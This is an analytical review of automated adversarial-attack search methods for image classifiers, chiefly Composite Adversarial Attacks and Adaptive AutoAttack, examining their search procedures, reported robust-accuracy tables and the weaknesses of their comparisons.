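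Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002), in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, introduced NSGA-II to find a whole front in one run. It is a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of candidates and breeds new ones from the better members. With the settings that Mao and colleagues chose, it works like this:

1. Create 20 random chains by drawing an attack, a magnitude and a step count for each position. Test them all.
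2. Sort them into fronts. The chains that no other chain dominates get rank 1. Set these aside, give rank 2 to the chains that nothing remaining dominates, and continue until every chain has a rank.
3. Pick parents by tournament. Draw two chains at random and keep the one with the better rank. If the ranks are equal, keep the one with fewer similar chains around it.
4. Breed ten new chains. Crossover joins the beginning of one parent to the end of another, and mutation alters single entries, for example from 100 steps to 125.
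5. Test the new chains, put them together with the 20 old ones and sort all 30 again. Fill the next population of 20 from rank 1 downwards. If only part of a front fits, keep its least crowded members.
6. Go back to step 3, until 40 generations have passed.

Steps 3 and 5 measure crowding by the crowding distance. For each objective, the algorithm sorts the chains in a front and takes the gap between each chain's two neighbours, divided by the full range of that objective. A chain's crowding distance is the sum of these gaps. The chains at either end get an infinite distance, so the chain that needs the least computation and the strongest chain take priority when there isn't room for the whole front. This spreads the population along the front instead of clustering it around one kind of chain. Old chains also compete with new ones, which Deb and colleagues call elitism, so the algorithm doesn't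 lose a good chain through an unlucky crossover.

The search tests about 20 + 40 × 10 = 420 chains, or one in every 214,000 of the nominal 90 million. Almost all the computation goes into running these chains on images. Sorting time grows with the square of the population size, according to *The First Proven Performance Guarantees for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II* (2023), but 30 chains form only 435 pairs to compare.

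### One chain from the front

With a finished front, users could choose between quick attacks and strong ones. Mao and colleagues plot such fronts for the search methods they compare, but they use the chain with the lowest L. Because L is a single weighted sum, the value of α determines which point on the front they choose.

In the invented example, R breaks ten more images than P but takes 300 more steps. R therefore has a lower L than P if α is below 10/300, or about 0.033, and a higher L if α is above that. Q never has the lowest L, because it beats P only if α is below 0.027 and beats R only if α is above 0.04. Yet Q is on the Pareto front and might suit someone who can run 250 steps but not 400. *ParetoChat* (2026) calls such points "unsupported" and warns that weighted sums can miss them when the options are discrete, as attack chains are. Weighted sums also tend to land on the extremes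 of a front, according to the textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024).

Mao and colleagues give α as 10e-4 for ℓ∞ and 10e-6 for ℓ2, which in standard computer notation are 0.001 and 0.00001. If the first term of L counts images, as the formula has it, three gradient attacks of 200 steps each add an ℓ∞ penalty of 0.6, less than the change in L from breaking a single image. The program would then pick the strongest chain it had tested, however slow, and use the step count only to break ties. SPSA may run for up to 1,000 steps, so a chain that includes it could have a slightly larger penalty. If the first term were instead a fraction between 0 and 1, the same 600 steps would add a penalty equal to 60 percentage points of accuracy, and the 200-step winner would be hard to explain. Counting images fits the result better, but it also means that the step count had almost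 no influence on the final choice.

It is also uncertain whether the search treated attack strength and computation as separate objectives. Mao and colleagues write that they used L, a single number, as the evaluation function for NSGA-II. If L was the only objective, each front would contain only chains with exactly equal L, and NSGA-II would have worked as an ordinary genetic algorithm. In the unrestricted space, α is zero, so there was only one objective in any case.

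"Multi-objective" has since gained another meaning in this field. In *MOS-Attack*, Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025) maximize several loss functions at once on each image, and reducing computation isn't one of their objectives. For m losses f₁ to f_m, their attack looks for K altered versions of the image that maximize the smallest of m numbers, where the i-th number is the highest value of fᵢ that any of the K versions reaches. The attack therefore always tries to raise the lowest of these numbers, and different versions can maximize different losses. Guo and colleagues replace the maximum and minimum with smooth approximations so that APGD can follow the gradient. With eight losses and five versions, their attack broke more images than eight separate APGD runs, one for each loss, on ten of 17 models, but the two success rates never differed by more than 0.2 percentage points. The losses conflicted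 very little. Of the adversarial examples they analysed on CIFAR-10, 61.3% scored highly on all eight. Three well-chosen losses worked about as well as the full set on the four models where they compared them. Unlike Mao and colleagues, they don't search over attacks or their order, but their attack could be used in a chain.

### Comparing search methods

Mao and colleagues tried three other search methods. Random search drew 100 chains and kept the best. Reinforcement learning trained a small neural network to propose chains, rewarding it for strong ones. Bayesian optimization fitted a model to the chains tested so far and used it to pick the most promising untested chain to test next.

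| Search method | Robust accuracy reached |
|---|---|
| Random search, 100 chains | 52.09% |
| Reinforcement learning | 51.44% |
| Bayesian optimization | 50.02% |
| NSGA-II | 49.18% |

NSGA-II found the strongest chain and took less time than reinforcement learning or Bayesian optimization. But the other methods' results are suspiciously weak. NSGA-II's 49.18% robust accuracy matches the main result on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, where MultiTargeted alone left 50.12%. Random search and reinforcement learning both found chains weaker than this single attack, even though the search space included it as a chain with two identity operations. Bayesian optimization beat it by only a tenth of a percentage point.

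Random search had less than a quarter as many trials as NSGA-II, but it still should have come closer. If it drew evenly from the 448 options, about five of its 100 chains would have included MultiTargeted at the full 8/255, yet its best chain did two points worse than MultiTargeted alone. Perhaps the draw was unlucky, or something else in the set-up hurt random search's results. The paper gives one figure for each method, and since all four involve chance, another run might have come out differently.

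*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) makes a fairer comparison, giving random search and a form of Bayesian optimization 100 trials each. Their results differed by 1.3% on average and by up to 8.0%. A better search method can therefore matter a good deal on some models, but the extra 320 trials probably account for some of the 2.9-point gap between random search and NSGA-II.

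## Composite Adversarial Attacks: what the searched chains achieved

Mao and colleagues first ran their search on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. The best ℓ∞ chain reduced the model's robust accuracy to 49.18%, compared with 49.25% for AutoAttack, a difference of seven images in 10,000. The chains' advantage was larger elsewhere, up to about two percentage points on ImageNet. In a contest without norm limits, they reduced two models' scores from nearly perfect to below 8%.

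### Seven models on CIFAR-10

Mao and colleagues tested their method on 11 defenses, seven of them on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. They reported results for two chains on each model. The transferred chain came from the first search, and they ran it unchanged on the other models. The direct chain came from a new search on the model under test. For comparison, they also searched for the best single attack in the pool, which was MultiTargeted, and the best ensemble, which consisted of MultiTargeted, PGD and PGD with the margin loss.

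| Model | AutoAttack | Best single attack | Searched ensemble | Transferred chain | Direct chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTrain | 49.25 | 50.12 | 49.58 | 49.18 | 49.18 |
| TRADES | 51.28 | 52.01 | 51.51 | 51.19 | 51.10 |
| AdvPT | 54.92 | 55.23 | 55.02 | 54.82 | 54.69 |
| MMA | 41.44 | 41.85 | 41.56 | 40.87 | 40.69 |
| JEM | 8.15 | 9.12 | 8.33 | 7.47 | 7.28 |
| PCL | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
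| Semi-Adv | 59.53 | 60.74 | 60.12 | 59.45 | 59.38 |

AdvTrain is the model used in the first search, so its two chains are the same. TRADES, AdvPT, MMA and Semi-Adv are variants of adversarial training. JEM trains the classifier as a generative model too, while PCL pushes the classes apart inside the network.

The chains beat AutoAttack on all seven models, but on AdvTrain, TRADES, AdvPT and Semi-Adv the transferred chain's lead was only seven to ten images. Both methods involve random draws and the paper gives one figure for each, so a second run might erase a lead that small. Yao and colleagues ran a different search program three times per model and found standard deviations of up to 0.2 points, which gives some idea of how much results vary between runs. The lead is also a net figure, so the chain may have missed images that AutoAttack broke. The tightest upper bound on robust accuracy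 would count an image as broken if either method succeeded, but Mao and colleagues don't report that number.

The transferred chain's leads of 57 images on MMA and 68 on JEM are harder to attribute to chance. They could matter on a leaderboard where 0.7 points once separated the top two entries, but they would hardly change anyone's opinion of either model. AutoAttack and the chains rank all seven models in the same order.

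The gaps between the older single attacks and the other attacks are much larger, and large enough to change a judgement about a model. PGD left MMA with 50.04% accuracy, almost nine points above AutoAttack, and FAB left JEM with 62.71%, which would have made JEM look like the most robust of the seven models. But MultiTargeted alone had already brought MMA down to 41.85% and JEM to 9.12%.

The searched ensemble was weaker than AutoAttack on every model. The ℓ∞ pool did not include FAB or Square Attack, so the search could not have rebuilt AutoAttack even if AutoAttack had been the best ensemble.

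### ImageNet and ℓ2 limits

Mao and colleagues also compared their chains with AutoAttack in three other settings:

| Setting | Model | AutoAttack | Transferred chain | Direct chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | AdvTrain | 69.26 | 69.22 | 69.20 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, ε = 0.5 | MMA | 66.09 | 65.98 | 65.95 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2, ε = 3 | AdvTrain | 36.3 | 35.18 | 35.07 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2, ε = 3 | AdvFree | 34.11 | 33.95 | 33.89 |
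| ImageNet, ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | AdvTrain | 40.03 | 38.30 | 38.21 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | FD | 21.54 | 19.41 | 19.27 |

The two ℓ∞ gaps on ImageNet, 1.73 and 2.13 points for the transferred chain, are the largest the paper reports under a norm limit. Mao and colleagues suggest that a task with more classes and larger images leaves more room for a good strategy, and they found that the base attackers produced more varied adversarial examples on ImageNet. The 0.16-point gain on AdvFree fits this explanation less well.

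The number of images behind these figures is also unclear. The paper reports using 1,000, but a score on 1,000 images must be a multiple of 0.1%, and 38.21% is not. If both attacks ran on the same images, most of the sampling error cancels out, and a gap of 1.73 points is real evidence of a stronger attack. If the AutoAttack figure came from a different sample of 1,000, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.2 points, which is larger than the gap. Later comparisons on RobustBench models give a better idea of how the chains rank against other methods.

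### How much of the gain comes from chaining

Going by the CIFAR-10 table, the transferred chain beats the searched ensemble by 0.55 points on average, and it is tempting to credit all of that to chaining. The code that Mao and colleagues released points to a more mixed explanation. Their scoring script, *test_attacker.py*, runs the first attack on the original image. It then runs each later attack twice, once from the original and once from the previous attack's output. With attacks A, B and C, this gives five altered pictures:

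A(x), B(x), B(A(x)), C(x) and C(B(A(x))).

The script counts the image as broken if any of the five pictures fools the model, which matches neither of the procedures described in the two versions of the paper. Three of the five pictures involve no chaining, so the score of a "chain" is the score of an ensemble of three unchained runs and two chained ones. It can't be worse than the score of an ensemble of the same three unchained runs.

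The paper doesn't report a score for A, B and C without the two chained runs, which would be needed to isolate the effect of chaining. The searched ensemble is the closest comparison, but it has different members and probably used less computation. The paper lists 800 gradient evaluations for both the ensemble and the chain, and its claim to be six times faster than AutoAttack is based on that figure. But the chain as written in the script would need 450 + 2 × 225 + 2 × 125 = 1,150. Some of the half-point difference may therefore come from making more attempts on each image.

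### Reading the winning chain

The best ℓ∞ chain runs MultiTargeted twice and then PGD with the Carlini-Wagner margin loss. Mao and colleagues explain the last attack by saying that its margin loss assists attacks based on cross-entropy. However, they confirm in their appendix that MultiTargeted also uses a margin loss, so no attack in this chain uses cross-entropy.

The remaining difference is that MultiTargeted keeps one target class for a whole run, while the Carlini-Wagner loss can switch between classes. Suppose a run towards "dog" has brought the dog score of a cat picture to within 0.3 of the cat score and then stalled, with "deer" 0.4 behind. Another run towards "dog" would not use the deer score. The Carlini-Wagner loss would also start with "dog", but it would switch to "deer" as soon as the deer score passed the dog score.

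This flexibility is probably most useful near the decision boundary, where a small change may be enough to produce any of several wrong classes. Further away, it can lead the attack towards a class that the model never predicts, as in Gowal and colleagues' toy example, so trying every class separately is safer. It therefore makes sense to run MultiTargeted first and the Carlini-Wagner loss last. Mao and colleagues did not report the reverse order, so this explanation is based on the formulas, not on an experiment.

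Their other ℓ∞ searches give it some indirect support. The appendix lists the winning chains for three other network architectures, three other small-image datasets and ImageNet. Six of these seven chains also begin with MultiTargeted twice and end with a different loss. Only two of the six end with the Carlini-Wagner loss. The other four end with PGD on cross-entropy, one of them with momentum. Changing the loss at the end seems to help, and which loss comes last may not matter much. The exception is MNIST, where the chain puts SPSA between two runs of MultiTargeted. SPSA doesn't need the model's gradients, so gradient masking may have been a bigger problem on that model.

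The exact step counts are less reliable. The search on DenseNet, one of the other architectures, returned the same chain as the first search, including the step counts of 50, 25 and 125. Two independent searches that each test about 420 chains would be very unlikely to pick the same one out of 90 million. Perhaps the second search started from the first one's result, or the searches chose from fewer settings than the paper describes.

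### Longer chains

Mao and colleagues also searched for ℓ∞ chains of one, two, five and seven attacks, and longer chains were stronger. The best single attack, MultiTargeted for 100 steps, reduced AdvTrain's robust accuracy to 50.12%, and the three-attack chain reduced it to 0.94 points below that.

The two-attack chain is the most informative because it was stronger than MultiTargeted alone and used less computation. It runs MultiTargeted for 50 steps and then PGD with the Carlini-Wagner loss for 100, which takes 550 gradient evaluations in a single pass, or 650 with the script's extra run. MultiTargeted alone took 900. The gain must therefore come from combining different losses, although the result doesn't show whether the second attack needed to start from the first one's output.

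Attacks after the third seem to add little. The five-attack chain starts like the three-attack one, with MultiTargeted for 50 steps and then 25. It continues with PGD on the Carlini-Wagner loss at 6/255, ordinary PGD at 2/255 and FGSM at 1/255, which changes each pixel by at most one intensity level.

Chain length mattered most in the unrestricted space and least under ℓ2 limits, where, according to Mao and colleagues, adding another attack is mostly like adding optimization steps.

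### One chain for many models

Mao and colleagues ran the chain from the first search on six more adversarially trained models. Three had a different architecture, and the other three were ResNet-50s, like the original, but trained on a different dataset. If each model needed its own attack, the chain should do poorly on these six.

| Model | AutoAttack | Transferred chain | Transferred chain's lead | Direct chain |
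|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 42.41 | 42.22 | 0.19 | 42.13 |
| DenseNet | 50.27 | 49.90 | 0.37 | 49.90 |
| Inception | 48.12 | 47.67 | 0.45 | 47.61 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 56.36 | 55.91 | 0.45 | 55.74 |
| MNIST | 88.61 | 88.32 | 0.29 | 88.24 |
| CIFAR-100 | 17.84 | 17.59 | 0.25 | 17.54 |

The transferred chain beat AutoAttack on all six models, by a third of a point on average. A new search on each model added less than a tenth of a point more, and Mao and colleagues call the benefit on DenseNet negligible. Anyone who uses the chain without running a new search therefore loses little. The results also mean that on these models the search mainly served to design one good fixed attack, much as Croce and Hein had done by hand.

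That may be because the models are so alike. All six had ordinary adversarial training, and Yao and colleagues describe the whole paper as focused on such defenses. Among the seven CIFAR-10 defenses, a direct search improved on the transferred chain most for JEM and MMA, but by less than 0.2 points. Mao and colleagues warn that a chain may not transfer from one type of defense to another. None of their norm-limited tests included a defense like thermometer encoding.

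### Black-box transfer

In another experiment, the attacker could compute gradients only on a substitute model. Mao and colleagues used each chain to make adversarial examples for the substitute, then tested those examples on a separate target model.

| Substitute → target | Best single attack | Searched ensemble | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet → VGG | 64.75 | 63.93 | 63.85 |
| ResNet → Inception | 67.34 | 66.05 | 66.21 |
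| VGG → ResNet | 67.21 | 65.23 | 64.98 |
| VGG → Inception | 63.42 | 61.33 | 60.81 |
| Inception → ResNet | 65.29 | 64.98 | 64.38 |
| Inception → VGG | 59.82 | 58.54 | 58.32 |

The chain beat the ensemble in five of the six comparisons, by 0.08 to 0.60 points, and lost when attacks were transferred from ResNet to Inception. The paper highlights a 3% drop in accuracy with VGG as the substitute model. That figure appears to compare the chain with the best single attack, which it beat by 2.23 and 2.61 points. With the same substitute, it beat the ensemble by 0.25 and 0.52 points.

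All six chains start with FGSM at 2/255 or 3/255 and include PGD with momentum, and none uses MultiTargeted. Mao and colleagues suggest that strong attacks may transfer poorly to other models. The search adapted to its goal here, since it put FGSM first every time, even though FGSM was too weak for the three-attack white-box chains.

These scores cannot replace a white-box test. The examples made on Inception left VGG with 58.32% accuracy, while a white-box chain left a VGG model with 42.13%. The search also needed access to the target, because it scored each candidate chain by the target's accuracy. With the usual 420 chains and 4,000 images, this would take about 1.7 million queries to the target.

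### From nearly 100% to below 8%

The most dramatic result comes from the bird-or-bicycle contest. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed letting attackers submit any picture, provided that human judges agree on what it shows. The contest began with a warm-up round that used a few fixed attacks. Mao and colleagues used the two leading models from that round, LLR and TRADESv2. LLR had scored 100% against every attack. TRADESv2 had scored 100% against image corruptions and SPSA, 99.5% against the spatial attack, and 95% against the Boundary attack, which uses only the model's decisions.

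The search could combine all of these except the Boundary attack, with no limit on the total change. The resulting chains left LLR with 7.9% accuracy and TRADESv2 with 4.0% on 250 test images. One of the strongest chains adds fog twice and then runs SPSA for 100 steps at 16/255. Mao and colleagues show examples from five strong chains, and all five end with SPSA.

"Composite Adversarial Attacks" concludes that such defenses are "severely overfitting to the single test attackers". Brown and colleagues had expected this overfitting in the warm-up, sometimes unintended by the designers. To show how easy it was, they wrote a few-line "defense" that adds random noise to the image and rounds the model's output to exactly 0 or 1. It stops SPSA and the Boundary attack completely but does nothing to make the model robust. A perfect warm-up score was therefore already weak evidence of robustness, and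 it is weaker now that the defenses have collapsed under combinations of the same attacks.

But, as in the illustration with FGSM and the spatial attack, the chain can also make changes that its parts cannot make alone. If F(x) is the picture x with fog and B(x) is the set of all pictures within 16/255 of x, the warm-up tested the model on F(x) and B(x) separately, while the chain searches B(F(F(x))), the pictures within 16/255 of one that already has two layers of fog. A model could be robust to mild fog and to small pixel changes on clear pictures, and still fail on these images. That failure need not be overfitting, just as it isn't overfitting when a model trained for 8/255 fails at 16/255.

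Two simple tests could separate these explanations. If LLR failed against a different attack within 16/255 of the original pictures, it would have overfitted to SPSA. If it failed on double fog alone, the fog would account for much of the fall. Mao and colleagues report neither test. Their result shows that passing each attack separately is weak evidence of robustness to combinations, but not how much of the 90-point fall comes from overfitting.

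It is also uncertain how many of the chain's pictures would have counted in the contest. The contest allowed large changes, but at least three judges had to look at each picture, and one doubtful judge was enough to reject it. Mao and colleagues print some examples and say that the meaning is still clear, but they don't report having judges check the pictures in this way.

The contest also let models abstain. The near-perfect scores match those on the leaderboard of the *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, which measures accuracy at 80% coverage, so a model could leave a fifth of the pictures unanswered. Mao and colleagues' script doesn't let models abstain and counts every wrong label as a failure. Letting a model skip only a fifth of the attacked pictures would raise 4.0% to 5% at most. But the full contest's rules let a model abstain on any altered picture as long as it answered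 enough of the clean ones. The outcome would then depend on how confident the wrong answers were, which the paper doesn't report.

Later researchers treated such combinations as a threat model in their own right. The attack in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (2022) also applies several changes in sequence, but it limits each one separately and can adjust their order during the attack. An evaluator who states these limits beforehand can treat a drop in accuracy as a failure under the agreed rules. The paper's code, *Composite-adv*, includes both the attack and a training method, so designers can prepare a model for the combinations it will face.

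## Adaptive AutoAttack: searching over loss functions and changes to the model

Adaptive AutoAttack, which Yao and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2021, also searches over loss functions and can remove or replace parts of the model that interfere with its gradients. The search by Mao and colleagues used a fixed loss for each attack and left the model unchanged. Adaptive AutoAttack found attacks at least three percentage points stronger than AutoAttack on ten of 24 defenses, all of which masked their gradients, added randomness or rejected suspicious images. The search made almost no difference on the best adversarially trained models.

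### What the program can choose from

Yao and colleagues studied published adaptive attacks, including those of Tramèr and colleagues, and listed the changes that experts kept making. The experts tuned settings, swapped one loss for another, and removed or approximated awkward layers. The program includes all of these changes as options. It needs access to the working model, including every step of its computation, but not to the training data or training method.

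There are eight base attackers: FGSM, PGD, APGD, FAB, Square Attack, the Carlini-Wagner attack, DeepFool and NES. DeepFool, like FAB, treats the decision boundary as flat and steps towards it. NES estimates the gradient from the model's outputs at many random points nearby, much as SPSA does. A grammar, meaning a small set of rules for building attacks out of parts, lets the program

- run a base attacker with chosen settings and a chosen loss;
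- start it from a random point;
- repeat it n times;
- average its gradient over n random draws, for models with random parts;
- stop it after n seconds;
- run one attack and, if it fails, run another.

Each rule produces an attack, so the rules can be nested. For example, the program could build five runs of APGD that average 20 gradients at each step, followed by Square Attack on the images they failed on. The settings have wide ranges. PGD can take 20 to 200 steps, with a step size between ε/1000 and ε. The pool also includes weak attacks such as FGSM, partly because a detector may accept an image made by a weak attack but reject one made by a strong attack.

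The last rule produces an attack ensemble, because every attack starts from the original picture, though Yao and colleagues call the result a sequence. The grammar has no rule for starting one attack from another's output, so the program cannot build the chains that Mao and colleagues searched for.

The program can choose among five losses:

| Loss | What the attack tries to do |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | Lower the probability of the right class |
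| Hinge | Raise the best wrong class above the right one (the margin loss) |
| L1 | Lower the right class's own score |
| DLR | Increase the margin relative to the gap between the first and third scores |
| Logit matching | Make the scores resemble those of an ordinary picture from another class |

Each loss can be untargeted, targeted, or the difference between the two. The four losses other than cross-entropy can use either logits or probabilities, which gives 4 × 3 × 2 + 3 = 27 versions. Some make little sense, since DLR was designed for logits and logit matching was designed for targeted attacks. Yao and colleagues kept these versions in the search space and relied on the search to rule them out.

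Logit matching is useful against detectors. One of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues re-tested added noise to each picture and rejected it if the scores changed too much. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. The detector looks for overconfident answers, which PGD tends to produce, and for answers that change under noise, which the Carlini-Wagner attack produces because it stops so close to the decision boundary. Tramèr and colleagues used logit matching to copy the scores of an ordinary picture, which cut the detection rate to 17%. Averaging over the noise as well reduced it to zero.

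### Changing the model

The program can change the model in two ways. It can delete any operation whose output has the same shape as its input. It can also use BPDA, which computes the gradient through a smooth stand-in for an operation. The stand-in can be the identity function, a single convolution that mixes the values at each pixel, or a small two-layer network. The program trains the last two to imitate the operation they replace.

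These changes produce a surrogate model f′. The program attacks f′ but tests every picture on the real model f, and counts a success only if f(x′) ≠ y. A bad surrogate can weaken the attack but can't produce a false success, so the measured robust accuracy is still an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

No single stand-in is best for every defense. Yao and colleagues compared the three using 50 steps of APGD with cross-entropy:

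| Stand-in | Robust accuracy, thermometer encoding | Robust accuracy, JPEG compression and reverse sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 18.5% | 9.6% |
| Single convolution | 8.9% | 10.3% |
| Two-layer network | 3.7% | 14.9% |

The reverse sigmoid is a layer that distorts the model's outputs to make its gradients misleading. Thermometer encoding is strongly non-linear, so the two-layer network imitates it best. The identity function works better for JPEG compression, perhaps because the trained stand-ins overfit to limited data. An expert who always used the identity would have overstated the accuracy of thermometer encoding by almost 15 points in this test.

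Sometimes removing a layer from the surrogate works much better than replacing it with a stand-in. Yao and colleagues added JPEG compression and the reverse sigmoid to JEM, the classifier that is also a generative model. With the best stand-in, the same APGD test left 84.0% accuracy. When the program deleted both layers from the surrogate, its attacks reduced the full model's accuracy to 5.24%. JEM without the extra layers scored 5.16%, so the layers had given it almost no protection.

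The shape rule limits what the program can delete. Thermometer encoding, for instance, has a larger output than input, so the program has to replace it with a stand-in.

### The search, step by step

The search works like this with its usual settings:

1. Choose the surrogate. Run APGD with cross-entropy for every possible stand-in and then for every possible deletion, and keep the changes that help most.
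2. Set aside the images that the ensemble has already broken, and draw 100 of the others at random.
3. Try 64 attacks on those 100 images, using the results so far to decide which attack to try next.
4. Retest the best 16 attacks on 200 images, then the best four on 400. Add the winner to the ensemble.
5. Go back to step 2 until the ensemble has three attacks.

A tree of Parzen estimators makes the proposals in step 3. It divides the finished trials into a good group and the rest, estimates how common each choice is in each group, and favors choices that are much more common in the good group. Suppose 12 of the best 16 trials used APGD (75%), but only 12 of the other 48 did (25%). The program would then propose APGD more often. For numerical settings, the method makes the same comparison with smooth curves instead of counts. The estimators form a tree because some settings exist only after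 certain choices. For example, there is a step size to set if the attack is PGD, but not if it is FAB.

Step 4 is successive halving. After each round, the search keeps a quarter of the attacks and doubles the number of images, so the next round takes half as many attack runs. The three rounds take 6,400, 3,200 and 1,600 runs, for a total of 11,200 for each attack added. Testing all 64 candidates on 400 images would take 25,600.

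Small samples often produce ties, so the score is not just the share of images broken:

score = share of images broken − λ × average cross-entropy after the attack.

Yao and colleagues describe the second term as a tie-breaker. With the minus sign as printed, it would favor the attack that leaves the model more confident in the right answer, presumably the opposite of what they wanted. The term matters little when one attack is clearly stronger. But once no attack in the pool can fool the model on any more images, the tie-breaker alone determines which attack is chosen. Yao and colleagues report that the second or third attack may then be a weak one such as FGSM or DeepFool, so in some of these three-attack ensembles, two of the attacks add little or nothing to the one strong attack.

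Choosing the surrogate before searching for attacks is a weakness of the design. The program uses only APGD with cross-entropy to make this choice, so it may miss a useful deletion if another feature of the defense makes that attack fail. It may also reject a surrogate that would help only a different attack. Searching over model changes and attacks together would avoid both problems, but would require testing many more combinations.

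For 18 of the 24 defenses, the first attack in the winning ensemble was a version of APGD. Only two of the 24 used cross-entropy, the usual loss in earlier PGD-based evaluations, while nine used the hinge loss. In a separate test on nine models, limiting the search to untargeted cross-entropy and L1 made the final score three points worse on average.

The attacks' settings mattered more. Yao and colleagues tested four older attacks with their software libraries' default settings and with the best settings the search found. Tuning lowered accuracy by 5.5 points on average. The largest drop, from 35.0% to 17.3%, came on a version of the voting networks that Tramèr and colleagues had broken by hand. The search had made the same kind of change as the experts, giving PGD more and larger steps.

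### Adversarially trained models

Yao and colleagues tested five adversarially trained models from near the top of RobustBench. AutoAttack and the search gave almost the same results on all five, as did a different method with a similar name, Adaptive Auto Attack, from Liu, Cheng and colleagues' *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022). Both groups abbreviate their method to A³.

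| Model | AutoAttack | Search (Yao and colleagues) | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| ULAT | 62.80 | 62.79 | 62.70 |
| AWP | 60.04 | 60.01 | 59.98 |
| Geometry | 59.64 | 59.56 | 59.53 |
| RST | 59.53 | 59.51 | 59.42 |
| HYDRA | 57.14 | 57.16 | 57.06 |

Liu and colleagues run PGD with a margin loss many times instead of searching over attacks. Before each run, they take a few steps that push the model's scores in some direction to find a starting point. The first round uses random directions, and later rounds favor those that led to successful attacks on this model. Each new round also drops the images with the lowest loss, since these are the furthest from being misclassified, and uses more steps on the others. The dropped images count as robust, so the result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy. The method gave lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack on all 47 models in its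 main comparison, by about 0.1 points on average.

Gaps this small are weak evidence of which method is best. When Yao and colleagues repeated their search, AWP scored 60.43%, 60.04% and 60.01%, and Geometry scored 59.22%, 59.32% and 59.56%. They reported the third run for every model, which happened to be the lowest for AWP and the highest for Geometry. The agreement between the three methods is more informative. A fixed ensemble, a search over many attacks and a better way of running PGD all reached nearly the same figure, so the remaining adversarial examples, if there are many, are hard for all three to find. However, the methods are not independent, because every effective attack the search found on these five models was a version of APGD, which AutoAttack also uses.

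AutoAttack did better than the search on three of the 24 defenses. On two of them, the difference was only one or two images in 10,000. On the third, a variant of adversarial training called Feature Scatter, AutoAttack reduced accuracy to 36.74% and the search to 37.11%. The search could choose from all four of AutoAttack's base attacks, but it stops after three attacks, so it couldn't have rebuilt AutoAttack. It also chooses each attack using at most 400 images. Liu and colleagues reduced Feature Scatter's accuracy to 36.31%, compared with 36.62% in their own run of AutoAttack, so even AutoAttack slightly overstated the defense's robustness.

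### Masking, randomness and detectors

The search did much better on models with an added defense mechanism:

| Defense | ε | AutoAttack | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gradient masking** | | | |
| Thermometer encoding | 4/255 | 2.29 | 1.96 |
| k-winners-take-all | 4/255 | 19.82 | 11.11 |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 4/255 | 64.91 | 63.56 |
| The same, with a longer time limit | 4/255 | 64.91 | 17.70 |
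| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained | 8/255 | 5.40 | 2.31 |
| JEM with JPEG compression and reverse sigmoid | 8/255 | 15.27 | 5.24 |
| **Randomness** | | | |
| Random input transformations | 4/255 | 22.30 | 12.14 |
| AWP with random rotation | 8/255 | 49.53 | 41.99 |
| JEM with random rotation | 8/255 | 22.29 | 13.45 |
| **Detectors** | | | |
| Detector trained on adversarial examples | 4/255 | 6.17 | 3.04 |
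| Confidence threshold, three attacks | 0.03 | 77.64 | 39.54 |
| Confidence threshold, eight attacks | 0.03 | 77.64 | 26.87 |
| Noise and boundary-distance test | 8/255 | 6.25 | 3.07 |

Yao and colleagues added BPDA to AutoAttack for models with non-differentiable parts, because AutoAttack's gradient attacks would otherwise have failed. This makes the comparison fairer and probably explains why the gain on thermometer encoding is so small. The gain over the ordinary AutoAttack would be larger.

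The search gained at least three points on ten defenses, but two of those results used special settings. The largest gain, 50.8 points on the confidence threshold, used eight attacks instead of the usual three, which gained 38.1. The second-largest gain, on adversarially trained k-winners-take-all, used a limit of 30 seconds per image instead of one. With the usual settings, the count falls to nine.

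The k-winners-take-all result shows that similar results from two attack methods don't establish that a model is robust. With the one-second limit, AutoAttack left 64.91% accuracy and the search left 63.56%. An evaluator might have taken this agreement as confirmation of robustness, but masking had made both methods overestimate it. The search's pool already included NES, but it was too slow to finish within that limit. With 30 seconds, NES reduced accuracy to 17.70%.

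For randomized models, the program found stronger attacks by averaging more gradients, repeating attacks and trying other losses. Yao and colleagues tested each resulting image ten times and reported the average. The results for the two models with random rotation are hard to interpret. Rotation lowered AWP's measured robust accuracy from 60.01% to 41.99%, so it seems to have made the model less robust. It raised JEM's from 5.16% to 13.45%, which could be real protection or could mean that the search missed some adversarial examples.

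Detectors need a different definition of robust accuracy because they can reject an image instead of classifying it. Yao and colleagues used the one from *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2019). It counts only the images for which the model accepts the original, the attacked version or both. Robust accuracy is the fraction of these images for which the model correctly classifies every version it accepts. Rejecting the attacked version therefore doesn't improve the score if the model already accepted and misclassified the original.

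None of the base attackers takes the detector into account. The program adapts to the detector only by selecting among attacks, because it counts a picture as a success only if the detector accepts it. For one detector, this was enough for the program to find untargeted FAB, whereas AutoAttack uses a targeted version.

In several cases the improvement would not have changed the verdict on a defense. AutoAttack had already reduced the robust accuracy of three of the ten defenses to below 7%, which is too low to rely on. The improvement matters most for the confidence threshold and adversarially trained k-winners-take-all, which looked robust under AutoAttack but not after a sufficiently extensive search.

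### Comparison with attacks designed by experts

Yao and colleagues compared their program with human-made attacks on three defenses, leaving the decisive technique out of the pool each time.

| Defense | AutoAttack | Search | Human-made attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold | 77.64 | 26.87 | 31.6 |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarially trained, 8/255 | 5.40 | 2.31 | 0.16 |
| Noise and boundary-distance test | 6.25 | 3.07 | 0 |

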